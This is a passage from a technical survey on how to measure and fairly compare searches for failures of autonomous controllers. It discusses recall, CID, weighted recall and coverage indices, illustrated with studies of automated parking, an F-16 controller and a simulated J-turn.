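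Sorokin and colleagues introduced CID in a study of an automated parking system and a digit classifier. Lower values are better, and zero means the search found a failure at every reference point. They illustrate the measure on a unit square with two failing regions and a reference grid with a spacing of 0.1. Finding a few failures in each region gives a CID of 0.163. Covering one region well and missing the other gives 0.237, and covering both well gives 0.084.

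CID is closely related to recall(r). It equals the area between the recall curve and 100%:

CID = integral from 0 to ∞ of (1 − recall(r)) dr.

CID therefore takes every radius into account, including large ones that nobody would choose. It is also a distance rather than a share, so a CID of 0.05 on one system can't be compared directly with 0.05 on another.

In the spike example, the dense search has a CID of 0.023 and the sparse search has a CID of 0.215. The missed islands make up 0.9% of the unsafe set but account for 47% of the dense search's score, because they are far from any failure that search found. If the dense search also found one failure in each island, its CID would fall from 0.023 to 0.012, while its recall at r = 0.025 would rise only from 99.1% to 100%.

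This sensitivity depends on where the islands are. If all five lay within 0.05 of the outer intervals, missing them would raise the CID by less than 0.001. An engineer could easily overlook such a small change, even if the islands came from a separate defect.

CID also depends on the reference set. Sorokin and colleagues prove that the error in CID shrinks in proportion to the spacing of the reference points, as long as the reference set includes points from every separate region. The 121-point grid for the spike example doesn't meet this condition. The dense search found exactly the grid's 36 failing points, so it would get a perfect CID of zero. The 151-point grid exaggerates the width of the first island and gives the same search a CID of 0.047, about twice the true value.

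Sorokin and colleagues describe CID as independent of the number of failures found, which allows comparisons between searches that found different numbers. The formula doesn't divide by that number, but finding more failures can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, so a search with a larger budget still has an advantage. Their general formula also allows an exponent q on the distances:

CID = (1/|Z|) × (sum over z in Z of d(z)^q)^(1/q),

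where d(z) is the distance from z to the nearest found failure. They use q = 1 in their experiments, which gives the ordinary average above. With q = 2, the score would depend on the size of the reference set: four times as many reference points with the same typical distances would halve it.

### The share of regions hit

An engineer looking for separate defects may care more about reaching each region once than about mapping any of them in detail. If the unsafe set has K regions U₁ to U_K, then

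share of regions hit = (number of regions that contain at least one found failure) / K.

The dense search hits 2 of the 7 regions, or 29%, and the sparse search hits all 7. This measure shows the missed islands, which barely affect volume recall. But it ignores size, so an island 0.0003 wide counts as much as an outer interval 0.868 wide. A single failure is also enough to count a region as found, even if the search has not established how far the region extends.

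The count also depends on which pieces qualify as regions. The spike example has at least eight slivers in addition to the seven larger regions. Including them would reduce the dense search's score from 2/7 to at most 2/15, so a report should state the minimum region size it counts. A reference grid can also change the count by missing a thin safe gap between two regions and merging them, or by breaking one thin region into several apparently separate pieces.

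A single region can contain several kinds of failure. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) compares ways of testing robot software using a grid of 5,075 cells over the input space, and separately counts distinct failure patterns. One strategy tested every cell and still missed four patterns, because inputs in the same cell can fail in different ways. With equal budgets, a search in Cartesian coordinates found 943 failures that all followed one pattern, while a search in coordinates based on the robot's task found 624 failures covering six patterns. These figures concern coverage of the input space rather than recall, but the same problem would arise if each cell were a failing region. An engineer who can classify failures by cause should therefore count causes as well as regions.

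### Recall weighted by operating probability

The measures so far ignore how often each condition occurs in practice. If p(x) is the probability density of condition x during operation, and C is the part of the unsafe set that the found failures cover, then

weighted recall = (integral of p over C) / (integral of p over U).

This is the probability that the next failure in operation will come from the part of the unsafe set that the search has covered.

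The weighting can reverse which search scores higher. Suppose the starting state in the spike example follows a normal distribution centred on zero, and r is 0.025. With a standard deviation of 1, the dense search's weighted recall is 88% and the sparse search's is 16%. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the dense search's falls to 0.5% and the sparse search's rises to 99.5%. The system then almost never starts in the outer intervals, so nearly all its failures come from the islands, especially the one at 0.52. The dense search therefore misses almost all the failures that would occur, even though it has found 99.1% of the unsafe set by volume.

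In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) measure a weighted recall without calculating these integrals. They simulate disturbances drawn from the operating distribution and keep 1,000 that cause failures as the reference set. Likely failures appear more often in this set, so counting its members already weights them by probability. Their measure, coverage, is the share of reference failures that have a found failure nearby. "Nearby" means no farther away than the fifth-nearest other reference failure, so the radius is smaller where reference failures are dense.

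One of their tests adds sensor errors to the F-16's ground-avoidance system, which is a conventional controller. After training, 41% of the disturbance sequences produced by adaptive stress testing led to failure, but its coverage was 0.2%. Their own method, which trains a diffusion model to generate failing sequences, had a failure rate of 69% and a coverage of 98%. The failure rate for adaptive stress testing varied greatly between the five random seeds, but its coverage was always close to zero.

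A sampled reference set can miss small failure regions. A region with 0.1% of the total failure probability contributes an average of one point to a reference set of 1,000, and has a 37% chance of contributing none. If a region has five or fewer reference points, the adaptive radius around each one extends to another region, because the fifth-nearest true failure lies there. A search may then get credit for the small region without finding any failure in it.

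Weighted recall also depends on the probability model. If engineers have underestimated how often a condition occurs, the measure gives too little weight to missing it. Unweighted recall has the same problem, because it in effect assumes that every condition in the test range is equally likely.

### Precision and recall of a predicted failure region

Some searches fit a surrogate model and return a predicted failure region instead of a list of points. Calling the predicted region P, with vertical bars again standing for size,

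recall = |P ∩ U| / |U|

precision = |P ∩ U| / |P|.

Recall measures how much of the unsafe set the surrogate model predicts, and precision measures how much of the predicted region is actually unsafe. Precision is necessary because a model could get 100% recall by predicting failure everywhere. Neither measure requires choosing r, but the surrogate still depends on a similar assumption about how far each simulation result influences the predictions around it. In a Gaussian process, a common type of surrogate, a length scale determines this distance.

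A surrogate for the spike example could give each state the label of the nearest point on the 121-point grid. It would predict failure beyond ±2.125, with 99.1% recall and 99.2% precision, but would miss every island.

Researchers also report classification accuracy, the share of the input space that the surrogate labels correctly. Accuracy is misleading when failures are rare. If the unsafe set fills 1% of the space, a surrogate that predicts no failures is 99% accurate but has a recall of zero.

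Most surrogates produce a probability of failure, so their precision and recall depend on the threshold for predicting a failure. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024) handles this with retention-recall curves. The method ranks a pool of samples by predicted probability of failure and calculates the share of the pool's failures among the top-ranked samples. It expresses the number of retained samples as a multiple m of the number of failures, which gives

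precision = recall / m.

For example, if recall reaches 100% when m is 2, half of the retained samples are failures. The curve shows the trade-off at every threshold, but recall is relative to the pool, so an island that contributed no samples to the pool can't lower recall.

Another approach is to approximate the failure region with simple shapes. In *Make Full Use of Testing Information*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) fit boxes to the hazardous regions of automated driving scenarios. They use boxes because many other methods produce irregular boundaries, which make sizes hard to calculate, especially with many parameters. They propose one measure of accuracy for proportion and another for distribution. Both are useful because boxes can have the right total volume and still be in the wrong places.

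### An ablation with two square failure regions

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, provide an example of these measures disagreeing on a problem with a known answer. Their method fits a Gaussian process to simulation results and uses three rules to choose new conditions to test:

- Exploration picks the condition where the surrogate is most uncertain.
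- Boundary refinement looks for conditions where the predicted probability of failure is close to 50%, which is where the surrogate places the edge of a failure region.
- Failure sampling draws conditions from the predicted failure region, favouring those that are likely in operation.

The method then estimates the total probability of failure by adding up the operating probability of every grid point that the surrogate labels as failing. With g(x) equal to 1 for those points and 0 for the others,

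estimated failure probability = (sum of p(x) g(x)) / (sum of p(x)).

The relative error is the absolute difference between this estimate and the true probability, divided by the true probability.

Moss and colleagues tested every combination of the rules on a function of two variables that fails inside two separate squares, one of which is less likely to occur in operation than the other. They gave each combination 90 samples and averaged the results over five random seeds.

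| Rules used | Failure rate | Error in failure probability | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4% | 4% | 98.0% |
| Boundary refinement | 41% | 94% | 96.0% |
| Failure sampling | 71% | 22% | 96.0% |
| Exploration and boundary refinement | 19% | 18% | 98.0% |
| Boundary refinement and failure sampling | 44% | 25% | 96.5% |
| Exploration and failure sampling | 32% | 10% | 97.6% |
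| All three | 30% | 4% | 97.8% |

Boundary refinement alone found about 37 failures per run, while exploration alone found about four. Yet exploration gave the more accurate estimate of the failure probability, which was off by 4% compared with 94% for boundary refinement. Moss and colleagues explain that boundary refinement must be combined with exploration to avoid concentrating on a single failure region.

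An accuracy of 96% is weak evidence that the surrogate found most of the unsafe set. In a separate experiment on the same function, about 5% of uniformly drawn samples failed, so a surrogate that predicted no failures would be about 95% accurate. If the squares fill 5% of the space and the surrogate mislabels 4% of it, its recall could be anywhere from about 20%, if every error is a missed failure, to 100%, if every error is a false alarm.

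In the separate experiment, which used 999 samples and three seeds, accuracy was still a poor guide to the error in the failure probability. Uniform sampling produced a surrogate with 99.1% accuracy and a 17% error. A Sobol sequence, which spreads points more evenly, reached 99.4% accuracy but had a 27% error. The full method was almost perfectly accurate and had a 0.7% error. Accuracy weights every part of the space equally, while the failure probability depends mostly on the likely part, so a small mistake there can matter more than a large one elsewhere.

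A small error in the failure probability doesn't guarantee high recall either, because false alarms can cancel out missed failures. This happens in the 121-point grid's total for the spike example, but the cancellation depends on all starting states being equally likely. If they follow the normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, the failure probability estimated by the surrogate based on the same grid is off by 99%.

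The squares and the paper's two other problems with known answers are toy functions with no controller or closed loop. Moss and colleagues also tested a neural network that detects runways in camera images, and found failures in 571 of 999 evaluations. They estimated its failure probability at 0.58%, but the true value was unknown, so they could not report the estimate's error or the classification accuracy. The estimate stabilized after about 400 evaluations, which is weak evidence of accuracy because an estimate can also stabilize when the search has missed a region.

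### Which measures to report together

A comparison with a known unsafe set should report at least three measures: the share of regions hit, recall at a stated r, and recall weighted by operating probability. The dense search hit 2 of 7 regions. Its recall was 99.1% at r = 0.025, but 0.5% when weighted by operating probability, assuming the starting states have a standard deviation of 0.5. Reporting only the 99.1% would suggest that the search had found almost all of the unsafe set.

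Reports should give the size and failure probability of each missed region alongside the share of regions hit, so that readers can tell a negligible region from a serious defect. They should give recall for several values of r, and a found failure should not count as covering any part of another region. CID is a useful addition for measuring how evenly the found failures are spread, but readers need to know the scale of each variable and the spacing of the reference set to interpret it.

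An evaluation of a method that predicts a failure region should report precision and recall instead of classification accuracy. It should also state whether the method overestimates or underestimates the failure probability, and by how much, since an underestimate could lead someone to approve an unsafe system. It should count regions where the search simulated a failure separately from those it only predicted.

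## Running the search and the reference on equal terms

A recall score compares the simulations an engineer ran to build the reference set with the ones the falsifier ran. If the two sets differ in anything besides how their conditions were chosen, the score reflects that difference as well as the quality of the search.

### The same system on both sides

The search and the reference must use the same controller, dynamics, time step, horizon and requirement. A different horizon alone can make the score wrong. In the spike example, where the horizon is five steps, a falsifier that simulates only four can't find the failures that take five, so its recall can't exceed about 92%. A falsifier that simulates six steps reports failures at states such as 2.10, which the reference set labels safe.

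When a search finds a failure that the reference set labels safe, either the two set-ups differ or the reference grid is too coarse, as the 121-point grid is at 0.52. Running that exact condition in the simulator that produced the reference set shows which explanation is right. If the run passes, the set-ups differ, and if it fails, the grid is too coarse. ARCH-COMP has a similar safeguard. Khandait and colleagues list a minimum simulation time for each benchmark and a sample step of 0.01 seconds for all benchmarks. An organiser then checks the failing inputs that teams submit.

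Using a simplified simulator for only one side distorts the comparison more. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 driving scenarios in both a fast, simplified simulator and a slow, detailed one. The two agreed on the outcome in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another. Most of that agreement was on safe runs, and only 11.3% of the detailed simulator's failures for one system and 25.4% for the other also occurred in fast simulation. A search in the fast simulator would therefore have low recall against a reference set from the detailed one, however good the search was.

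Some simulators also give different outcomes for the same condition. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) therefore simulates each newly found case three more times, then uses ten repetitions at the end to calculate how often the result recurs. The reference set needs the same repeated runs, because a label based on one run may not recur either.

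### A budget that counts every simulation

Every search in a comparison needs the same budget, but tools often come with their own limits. In ARCH-COMP 2026, several tools used up to 1,500 simulations per trial, while the reinforcement-learning tool CRLFal stopped at 100. A low score for a tool with a small budget may be weak evidence about its search method. In *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023), the falsifier OGAN needed at least 300 simulations to succeed in half its trials on one benchmark, so a limit of 100 would have made it look much weaker.

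Simulations used for training are easy to leave out when counting how much simulation a search used. SimFusion trains a classifier to predict where the fast and detailed simulators will agree, then uses the detailed one only where it predicts they will differ. In an emergency-braking test, it took 44 seconds of search per failure found. Collecting the training data took another 7.4 hours. Dividing that time among six searches raises the figure to 62 seconds per failure. Counting all of it toward a single search would raise it to about 152 seconds, slightly worse than the 142 seconds for an ordinary search in the detailed simulator. If a search finds many failures in its first simulations, before it could have learned anything about the system, training simulations may have been left out of the count.

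Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues gave each method equal time rather than an equal number of runs. Three hours allowed an average of 663 runs in the fast simulator and 360 in the detailed one. A time limit makes sense when the searches use different simulators, but a limit on the number of runs is easier to reproduce when they share one, because it doesn't depend on the computer.

### Every failure from every run

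Measuring recall requires each search to continue after its first failure until it has used its whole budget. If no run in the data contains more than one failure, the searches probably stopped early.

The log must also include failures that the search found and then discarded. Evolutionary methods keep a small population of promising conditions and replace most of it in each round. In the braking test, SimFusion's population held 20 scenarios, but its archive of everything it had simulated contained 247 failures per search on average. A report based on the final population could have listed at most 20. If the number of logged failures never exceeds the population size, the log is probably incomplete.

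In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) show what a full record contains. They search for inputs on which a learned model of an environment makes bad predictions. This tests a predictor rather than a controller, but the same record would suit a closed loop. They keep the values, random seeds and result for each seed of every reported input. They also keep the order of all the queries, so recall can be calculated later at any smaller budget.

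Methods also need to be scored on equal numbers of points. Delecki and colleagues gave every method the same number of simulations, then scored each on 1,000 samples drawn after training. A method scored on more samples would have covered more of the reference set even if it were no better.

Most searches make random choices, so a single run can be badly misleading. In the braking test, six searches that used only the detailed simulator found 69, 32, 150, 74, 85 and 47 failures, and six that used a surrogate model found between 124 and 198. The surrogate searches found more than twice as many on average, but someone who ran each method once could have seen 150 against 124 and concluded that the surrogate was worse. Shi and colleagues used 64 restarts per method in their main comparison. In another comparison, they gave every method the same random starting queries so that a lucky start couldn't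 favour one of them.

### Random sampling and the recall curve

Every comparison should include random sampling as a baseline for recall. A random sample of n distinct conditions from a grid of N finds, on average, a share n/N of any set, whatever its size. A search that reaches 60% recall after visiting 60% of the grid has done no better than chance. Sorokin and colleagues included this baseline in their study of automated parking, and their guided searches didn't beat it.

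A plot of recall against budget shows more than a single score, because one search may lead after 100 simulations and another after 1,000. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) is a good example to follow, although it tests image classifiers, a language model and a code generator instead of closed loops. It combines four kinds of input corruption, such as blur and noise, at six levels each, and evaluates all 1,296 combinations. Its reference set contains the combinations with the best trade-offs between harming the model's performance and keeping the input close to the original. It then plots the share of this set that each search has found.

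Random sampling should produce a roughly straight line on such a plot, with an area of 0.5 beneath it. Arif and colleagues' random search had areas between 0.49 and 0.53 on all eight of their reference sets. An area far from 0.5 over many seeds would suggest a fault in the set-up, such as random runs that repeat conditions when they shouldn't.

The comparison also depends on what the horizontal axis counts. Arif and colleagues allowed each search 6,480 proposals, five times the number of combinations, and reused the stored result whenever a search repeated a combination. They plot recall once against all proposals and once against new combinations only. A search that often repeats itself looks better on the second plot, which is fair if repeats can reuse stored results, but not if each repeat requires another simulation.

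### Keeping the reference set out of tuning

Choosing a search method's settings by their recall on a reference set can inflate the recall later reported on that set. Arif and colleagues chose the settings for their own method, TESTNAV, this way. They tried 64 combinations of settings in 5,120 runs, chose the one that most often recovered at least 99.9% of the reference set, and then reported recall on the same reference sets. Their genetic-algorithm baseline used the settings chosen for TESTNAV, so it didn't get the same advantage.

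This mistake shows up as a drop in recall when someone runs the method with the same settings on a new system. It can't be seen in the final recall curve. Tuning on one controller and scoring on another, with the same amount of tuning for each method, avoids the mistake. Shi and colleagues used one group of settings for three different grids of inputs to the same world model. They re-tested the selected inputs with new random seeds only after the search ended, so the results couldn't influence it.

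The function that guides the search can also contain knowledge of the answer. For ARCH-COMP 2026, the ATheNA tool's team wrote such functions by hand after reverse-engineering the models. For one gearbox requirement, the function steers the first three throttle values towards 35%, 0% and 50% and gives no weight to the automatic robustness score. An engineer testing a familiar system could reasonably do the same, but the result then measures the engineer's knowledge as well as the search algorithm.

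### Replaying searches on a stored grid

Replay makes most of these conditions easier to meet. The engineer simulates every grid condition once and stores the outcomes. Each search then runs as usual, except that a program looks up the stored result instead of running a new simulation. The search and the reference therefore share the same controller, dynamics, time step, horizon and requirement.

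Replay also reduces the number of simulations needed for repeated searches. Ten search methods with 30 seeds each and a budget of 600 simulations per run would need 180,000 simulations. With a stored grid of about 1,000 conditions, they need only the 1,000 or so used to build the grid. The stored data should include the robustness score, which optimisers need. Storing the full trajectory is better still, because the engineer can then change the requirement and relabel the grid without new simulations.

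With this method, a search that works with continuous values has to round them to the nearest grid point, as TESTNAV does, so it can't find anything between the points. If the simulator is random, replay returns the same stored outcome every time, which hides the variation a search would meet in practice.

### The J-turn study

In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) used replay to test a search on a driving controller. The controller, G-Maneuver, performs a J-turn, in which a car drives in reverse, spins 180 degrees and continues forwards in the same direction of travel. It gives a fixed command in each of five phases and switches phases when the car meets certain conditions.

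The approach comes from *ManeuverGPT Agentic Control for Safe Autonomous Stunt Maneuvers* (Azdam, Doma and Arab, 2025). Language-model agents propose commands, a simulator runs them, and the agents revise them using text feedback on heading error, collisions and jerkiness. Unusually, the method learns without retraining a neural network. With a simulated sedan, 90.11% of trials ended within 10 degrees of a full reversal.

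Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran the controller once under each of 1,152 conditions, which combine six dimensions:

| Dimension | Levels |
|---|---|
| Weather | clear, cloudy, fog, rain |
| Wait before the manoeuvre | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 seconds |
| Reverse speed at which steering begins | 6, 10, 14, 18 m/s |
| Heading change at which counter-steering begins | 75, 90, 105 degrees |
| Time of day | day, night |
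| Driving time after the manoeuvre | 0, 5, 10 seconds |

They accepted a trial if the car turned within 10 degrees of 180 while the controller was active, and had almost stopped rotating and sliding during its last half second. Of the 1,152 trials, 215 met the first condition and 195 met both. The other 957 failed, and in 299 of these the car turned less than 30 degrees.

The requirement had a large effect on the result. The simulator's built-in score allowed an error of 25 degrees, kept measuring after the controller had handed back control, and rejected any run with a collision flag. It passed 156 trials, only 80 of which were among the 195 that the stricter test accepted. A search that used the built-in score could therefore have visited the whole grid and still had a recall of 41% against the stricter test. The pair of switching thresholds with the highest success rate under the built-in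 score, 54.2%, had no trials that passed the stricter test.

The search that Chandra Shekar and colleagues replayed on this grid has four stages:

1. It tests every combination of the lowest and highest levels of the five ordered dimensions, in each kind of weather (128 trials).
2. Where two tested conditions differ in only one dimension and have different outcomes, it tests the condition halfway between them, and continues until the change lies between neighbouring levels (60 trials).
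3. It tests conditions at the central levels, to look for changes that the extremes don't reveal (32 trials).
4. It tests every neighbour of each accepted condition (411 trials).

The second and fourth stages repeat until they add nothing new. The search stopped after 631 trials (54.8% of the grid) and had found 181 of the 195 accepted conditions.

The 14 accepted conditions that the search missed form two islands, both with counter-steering at 75 degrees. One contains 12 of 96 conditions at a reverse speed of 14 m/s, and the other contains 2 of 96 at 18 m/s. The search tested 36 conditions in the first group of 96 and 32 in the second, and all of them were rejected. Picking 36 at random from the first group would have had only about a 0.2% chance of missing all 12. The search therefore tested enough conditions there but chose them badly. Its last stage spreads outwards from accepted conditions,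 so it can't reach an island surrounded by rejected ones.

These results describe recall of the accepted conditions, which is useful for choosing where to test a real car safely. A falsifier searches for the rejected ones. Since 181 of the search's 631 trials were accepted, it visited 450 of the 957 rejected conditions, a recall of 47%. Chandra Shekar and colleagues don't report a random baseline, but we can calculate from the grid size what 631 random trials would find on average.

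| Set being scored | Size | Found by the search | Expected from random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted conditions | 195 | 181 (92.8%) | 107 (54.8%) |
| Rejected conditions | 957 | 450 (47.0%) | 524 (54.8%) |
| Accepted, 14 m/s island | 12 | 0 | 6.6 |
| Accepted, 18 m/s island | 2 | 0 | 1.1 |

The same 631 trials found many more accepted conditions than random sampling would be expected to, but fewer failures. Random sampling would also have about an 80% chance of reaching both islands. A recall figure therefore means little without the name of the set being scored. The set's size matters too, because with 957 failures and 631 trials, recall could not have exceeded 66% even if every trial had found a different failure.

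The grid's reverse-speed and heading thresholds are part of the controller, so the grid covers 12 versions of the controller under 96 conditions each. Six versions have no accepted conditions. Of the other six, the search found every accepted condition for four and none for two. An engineer who plans to use one version needs the recall for that version, but the pooled recall of 92.8% doesn't match the recall of any version.

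The time of day and the driving time afterwards had almost no effect on acceptance, so the grid contains six near-identical repeats of each of 192 physical conditions. If repeats always had the same outcome, the number of accepted trials would be a multiple of six, but 195 isn't. Some outcomes must vary from run to run, and the island with two accepted trials may reflect that variation more than a real region of success. The search makes no random choices, so running it with new seeds wouldn't help, and only a second run of the grid would show which islands persist.

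The grid also records only how the simulated car behaves. In two J-turns with a real car, the heading changed by 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, both within the tolerance. But the average peak sideways acceleration in accepted simulated trials was 3.5 times that of one real run and 11 times that of the other. The higher speeds in simulation don't fully explain this gap.

### Scenario Coverage Index and boundary coverage

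Chandra Shekar and colleagues also scored the search with two measures of coverage. One is the Scenario Coverage Index (SCI), which Chandra Shekar and Arab (2026), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, define as a weighted average of the share of levels tested in each dimension:

SCI = sum over k of wₖ × (levels of dimension k tested) / (levels of dimension k),

where the weights wₖ add up to 1. The search has an SCI of 1, the highest possible value, even though it missed both islands and never tested one of the 12 versions of the controller.

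A perfect SCI is easy to get because the index ignores combinations. Each trial tests one level of every dimension, and no dimension of the J-turn grid has more than four levels, so four well-chosen trials would be enough. Chandra Shekar and Arab's original example has five dimensions with 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 levels, or 15,120 combinations. Their set of just over 1,000 scenarios had an SCI of 1, but nine well-chosen scenarios would have been enough.

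Boundary coverage is the share of the boundary between acceptance and failure that the search has tested. If B is the set of accepted conditions with at least one rejected neighbour, and E is the set of tested conditions, then

boundary coverage = |B ∩ E| / |B|.

Every accepted condition in the J-turn grid has a rejected neighbour, so B contains all 195 accepted conditions. Boundary coverage therefore equals recall of the accepted conditions, which is 181/195, or 0.928. The two would differ on a grid with a large safe region, because accepted conditions deep inside that region aren't part of the boundary.

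Unlike SCI, boundary coverage falls when a search misses an island. But it counts only accepted conditions, so it is a poor substitute for recall of failures. If a single failing condition lies inside a safe region, the boundary around it consists of its safe neighbours. A search could test all those neighbours and get full boundary coverage there without ever simulating the failure.

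## How search algorithms compare with random sampling

Guided searches usually find a first failure sooner than random sampling and often find more failures in total, but they don't necessarily cover more of the unsafe set. In the most direct comparison, Sorokin and colleagues' study of automated parking, random sampling covered the failures better on average than any of the guided searches.

Few studies score searches against a reference set, and most of those don't involve a learned controller. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) tests learned controllers but reports the number of failures found instead of recall.

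| Study | System tested | Conditions searched | Reference | Budget and runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorokin and colleagues | Automated parking | 3 scenario parameters | Failures on a grid of 15,625 points | 2,000 simulations, 10 runs |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7 learned and 5 conventional controllers | 2 system parameters | Map of 400 settings | 100 settings, 3 runs |
| Arif and colleagues | Image classifier, paraphrase detector, code generator | 4 corruptions at 6 levels | Best trade-offs among 1,296 combinations | 6,480 proposals, 10 runs |
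| Delecki and colleagues | Conventional controllers, including a lunar lander and an F-16 | 400 disturbance values (lander), 1,200 (F-16) | 1,000 randomly sampled failures | 100,000 simulations, 5 runs |

### The parking study

The parking system drives a car to a free space along a precalculated path and uses a lidar-based obstacle detector. Sorokin and colleagues class it as a deep-learning system, but a separate planner and path follower steer the car, so it isn't strictly a learned controller.

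In the test, a pedestrian hidden behind an object walks into the car's path. The search sets the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian starts walking. Two scores measure how close the car came to the pedestrian and how fast the car was moving at that moment. A run fails if the car was too close and too fast. The study used three definitions of failure, each stricter than the last.

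The reference set consists of 15,625 simulated runs, covering every combination of 25 values of each parameter. The simulations took 43 hours according to one passage of the paper and 86.8 hours according to another. Under the broadest definition of failure, 558 runs failed (3.6%). The middle definition left 90 failures (0.6%), and the strictest left 62 (0.4%).

The comparison covers random sampling and two guided searches, NSGA-II and OMOPSO. NSGA-II is a genetic algorithm that recombines and mutates a population of 40 conditions, keeping those with the best trade-offs between the two scores. OMOPSO moves a swarm of candidates through the space towards good trade-offs it has already found. The table gives the average Coverage Inverted Distance (CID), which is the mean distance from each reference failure to the nearest failure found, so lower is better.

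| Definition of failure | NSGA-II | OMOPSO | NSGA-II with added diversity | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadest | 0.231 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.073 |
| Middle | 0.338 | 0.326 | 0.243 | 0.171 |
| Strictest | 0.438 | 0.451 | 0.313 | 0.272 |

Random sampling had the lowest average CID under every definition. Under the broadest definition, all ten random runs had a lower CID than every NSGA-II run. Among all pairs of one random run and one NSGA-II run, the random run had the lower CID in 91% under the middle definition and 77% under the strictest.

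The paper is inconsistent about how many of these differences are statistically significant. Its introduction says that random sampling beat NSGA-II under one definition and tied under the other two. But in the detailed results, the differences are significant under both the broadest and the middle definitions (p = 0.0019 for each, against a threshold of 0.05), and only the strictest definition gives a non-significant result (p = 0.084).

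In Sorokin and colleagues' results, the average difference between NSGA-II and random sampling stays about the same as the definition gets stricter (0.158, 0.167 and 0.166), although they say it shrinks. The standard deviation between runs rises from 0.004 to 0.140 for random sampling and from 0.055 to 0.225 for NSGA-II, which makes a difference of the same size harder to detect with ten runs.

Counting failures reverses the ranking of NSGA-II and random sampling. In one run under the broadest definition, NSGA-II found 429 failures and random sampling found 89. Plots of these runs show NSGA-II's failures packed closely together and random sampling's spread across the unsafe set. OMOPSO's failures were more scattered than NSGA-II's, but it found 57, fewer than random sampling.

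The guided searches had poor coverage even though the researchers chose several of their settings by comparing coverage in preliminary experiments, which favored these searches and makes the result more convincing. The researchers also repeated the scoring with four other reference sets, which had fewer points or a different arrangement, and random sampling had the best average every time. Random sampling also beat all the guided searches on a classifier of handwritten digits, under three definitions of failure.

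The evidence that guided search finds the first failure faster than random sampling is weaker than it looks. NSGA-II found its first failure in iteration 1.5, 4.5 and 3.4 on average under the three definitions, compared with 5, 7 and 10 for random sampling. But if an iteration means 40 simulations for both methods, the failure shares in the reference grid imply that random sampling should need only about 1.3, 4.8 and 6.8 iterations. Compared with these expected values, NSGA-II was clearly faster only under the strictest definition, where it took about half as many iterations.

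### Adding diversity

The diversified version of NSGA-II adds a score that rewards distance from earlier tests and, in each generation, replaces the worst members of the population with random ones. Sorokin and colleagues report that these changes closed 60.6% of the CID gap between NSGA-II and random sampling for parking and 43.7% for the digit classifier, a mean of 52.1%. In the parking test, the changes closed about 49% of the gap under the broadest definition, 57% under the middle one and 75% under the strictest.

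Some of this improvement may come from the random replacements. The study didn't test the two changes separately, so it can't show how much the diversity score contributed.

The diversified search may still be the better choice when the number of simulations is limited. Random sampling overtook it only after about 500 simulations under the middle definition and 1,500 under the strictest.

### The Pareto dimension argument

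Sorokin and colleagues explain the poor coverage geometrically. A run is Pareto-optimal if no other run is at least as good on every score and better on one. In a search for close approaches at high speed, this means that any run that came closer to the pedestrian was slower, and any faster run stayed farther away. The scores of the Pareto-optimal runs form the Pareto front.

With two scores, the front is at most a curve, while the failing runs fill an area on a plot of the scores. With m scores, the front has at most m − 1 dimensions, while the failing runs fill a region with m. The paper makes the same argument about test conditions with n parameters, where the conditions on the front have at most n − 1 dimensions and the failure region has n. A search that converges on the front therefore can't fill the failure region.

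An invented example shows how much a search could miss. Suppose two parameters each run from 0 to 1. One score is the distance from the point (0.3, 0.5) and the other is the distance from (0.7, 0.5). A run fails if both distances are below 0.5. The failing conditions form a lens-shaped region with an area of about 0.40. The Pareto-optimal conditions are the line segment between the two points, because for any point off the segment, some point on it is closer to both.

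If each failure found covers everything within 0.05 of it, a search that filled the segment would have a recall of about 12%. One hundred random simulations would average about 52%, even though around 60 of them would be safe.

The argument can fail when many conditions tie for the best possible scores, because all of them are then Pareto-optimal and can fill a region of full dimension. The argument also applies to optimisers with a single score, which usually converge on one point. A point has even fewer dimensions than a curve, so switching to a single score wouldn't solve the problem.

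A more serious problem is that the argument is about where a search ends up, but the study scored failures from every generation. Failures found on the way to the front can cover parts of the region that the front doesn't reach. In the example, a search that ran 50 random simulations and then 50 along the segment would have a recall of about 39%. That is higher than the 12% for the segment alone, but still lower than the recall of 100 random simulations.

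OMOPSO and NSGA-II used the same two scores and so had the same front to find, but under the broadest definition OMOPSO's CID was less than half of NSGA-II's. Coverage therefore depends on how a search spends its budget on the way to the front, as well as on the front itself. NSGA-II spent much of its budget on conditions close to failures it had already found.

### When the Pareto front is the target

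Arif and colleagues' TESTNAV also uses NSGA-II, but it beat random search in all eight of their comparisons. Its area under the recall curve was between 0.65 and 0.73, while random search stayed close to the expected 0.5.

The two studies' results are compatible because the studies used different reference sets. TESTNAV's was the Pareto front, the 12 to 30 combinations with the best trade-offs between harming the model's performance and resembling the original input. NSGA-II searches for exactly those combinations. The parking study's reference set was the whole failure region, most of which NSGA-II's ranking does not favor.

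Even with a matching target, recovering the whole front required testing 36% to 89% of all combinations. Simpler searches that combined the two scores into one had a larger area than TESTNAV in five of the eight comparisons.

Arif and colleagues also ran the same evolutionary algorithm with only one score, the harm to the model's performance. Its area under the recall curve fell to between 0.19 and 0.38, well below that of random search. It kept choosing severe corruptions that left the inputs hard to recognise, so it found most of the reference set late. A falsifier that searches only for the most severe failures could miss mild ones in the same way.

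### Robustness maps of learned controllers

Zhang and colleagues searched for small changes to a system that make its controller fail. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, for example, they varied properties such as the cart's mass and the force of each push. For each setting, a falsifier looked for the run with the lowest robustness score, which took many simulations. An outer search chose the next setting using either CMA-ES or random sampling.

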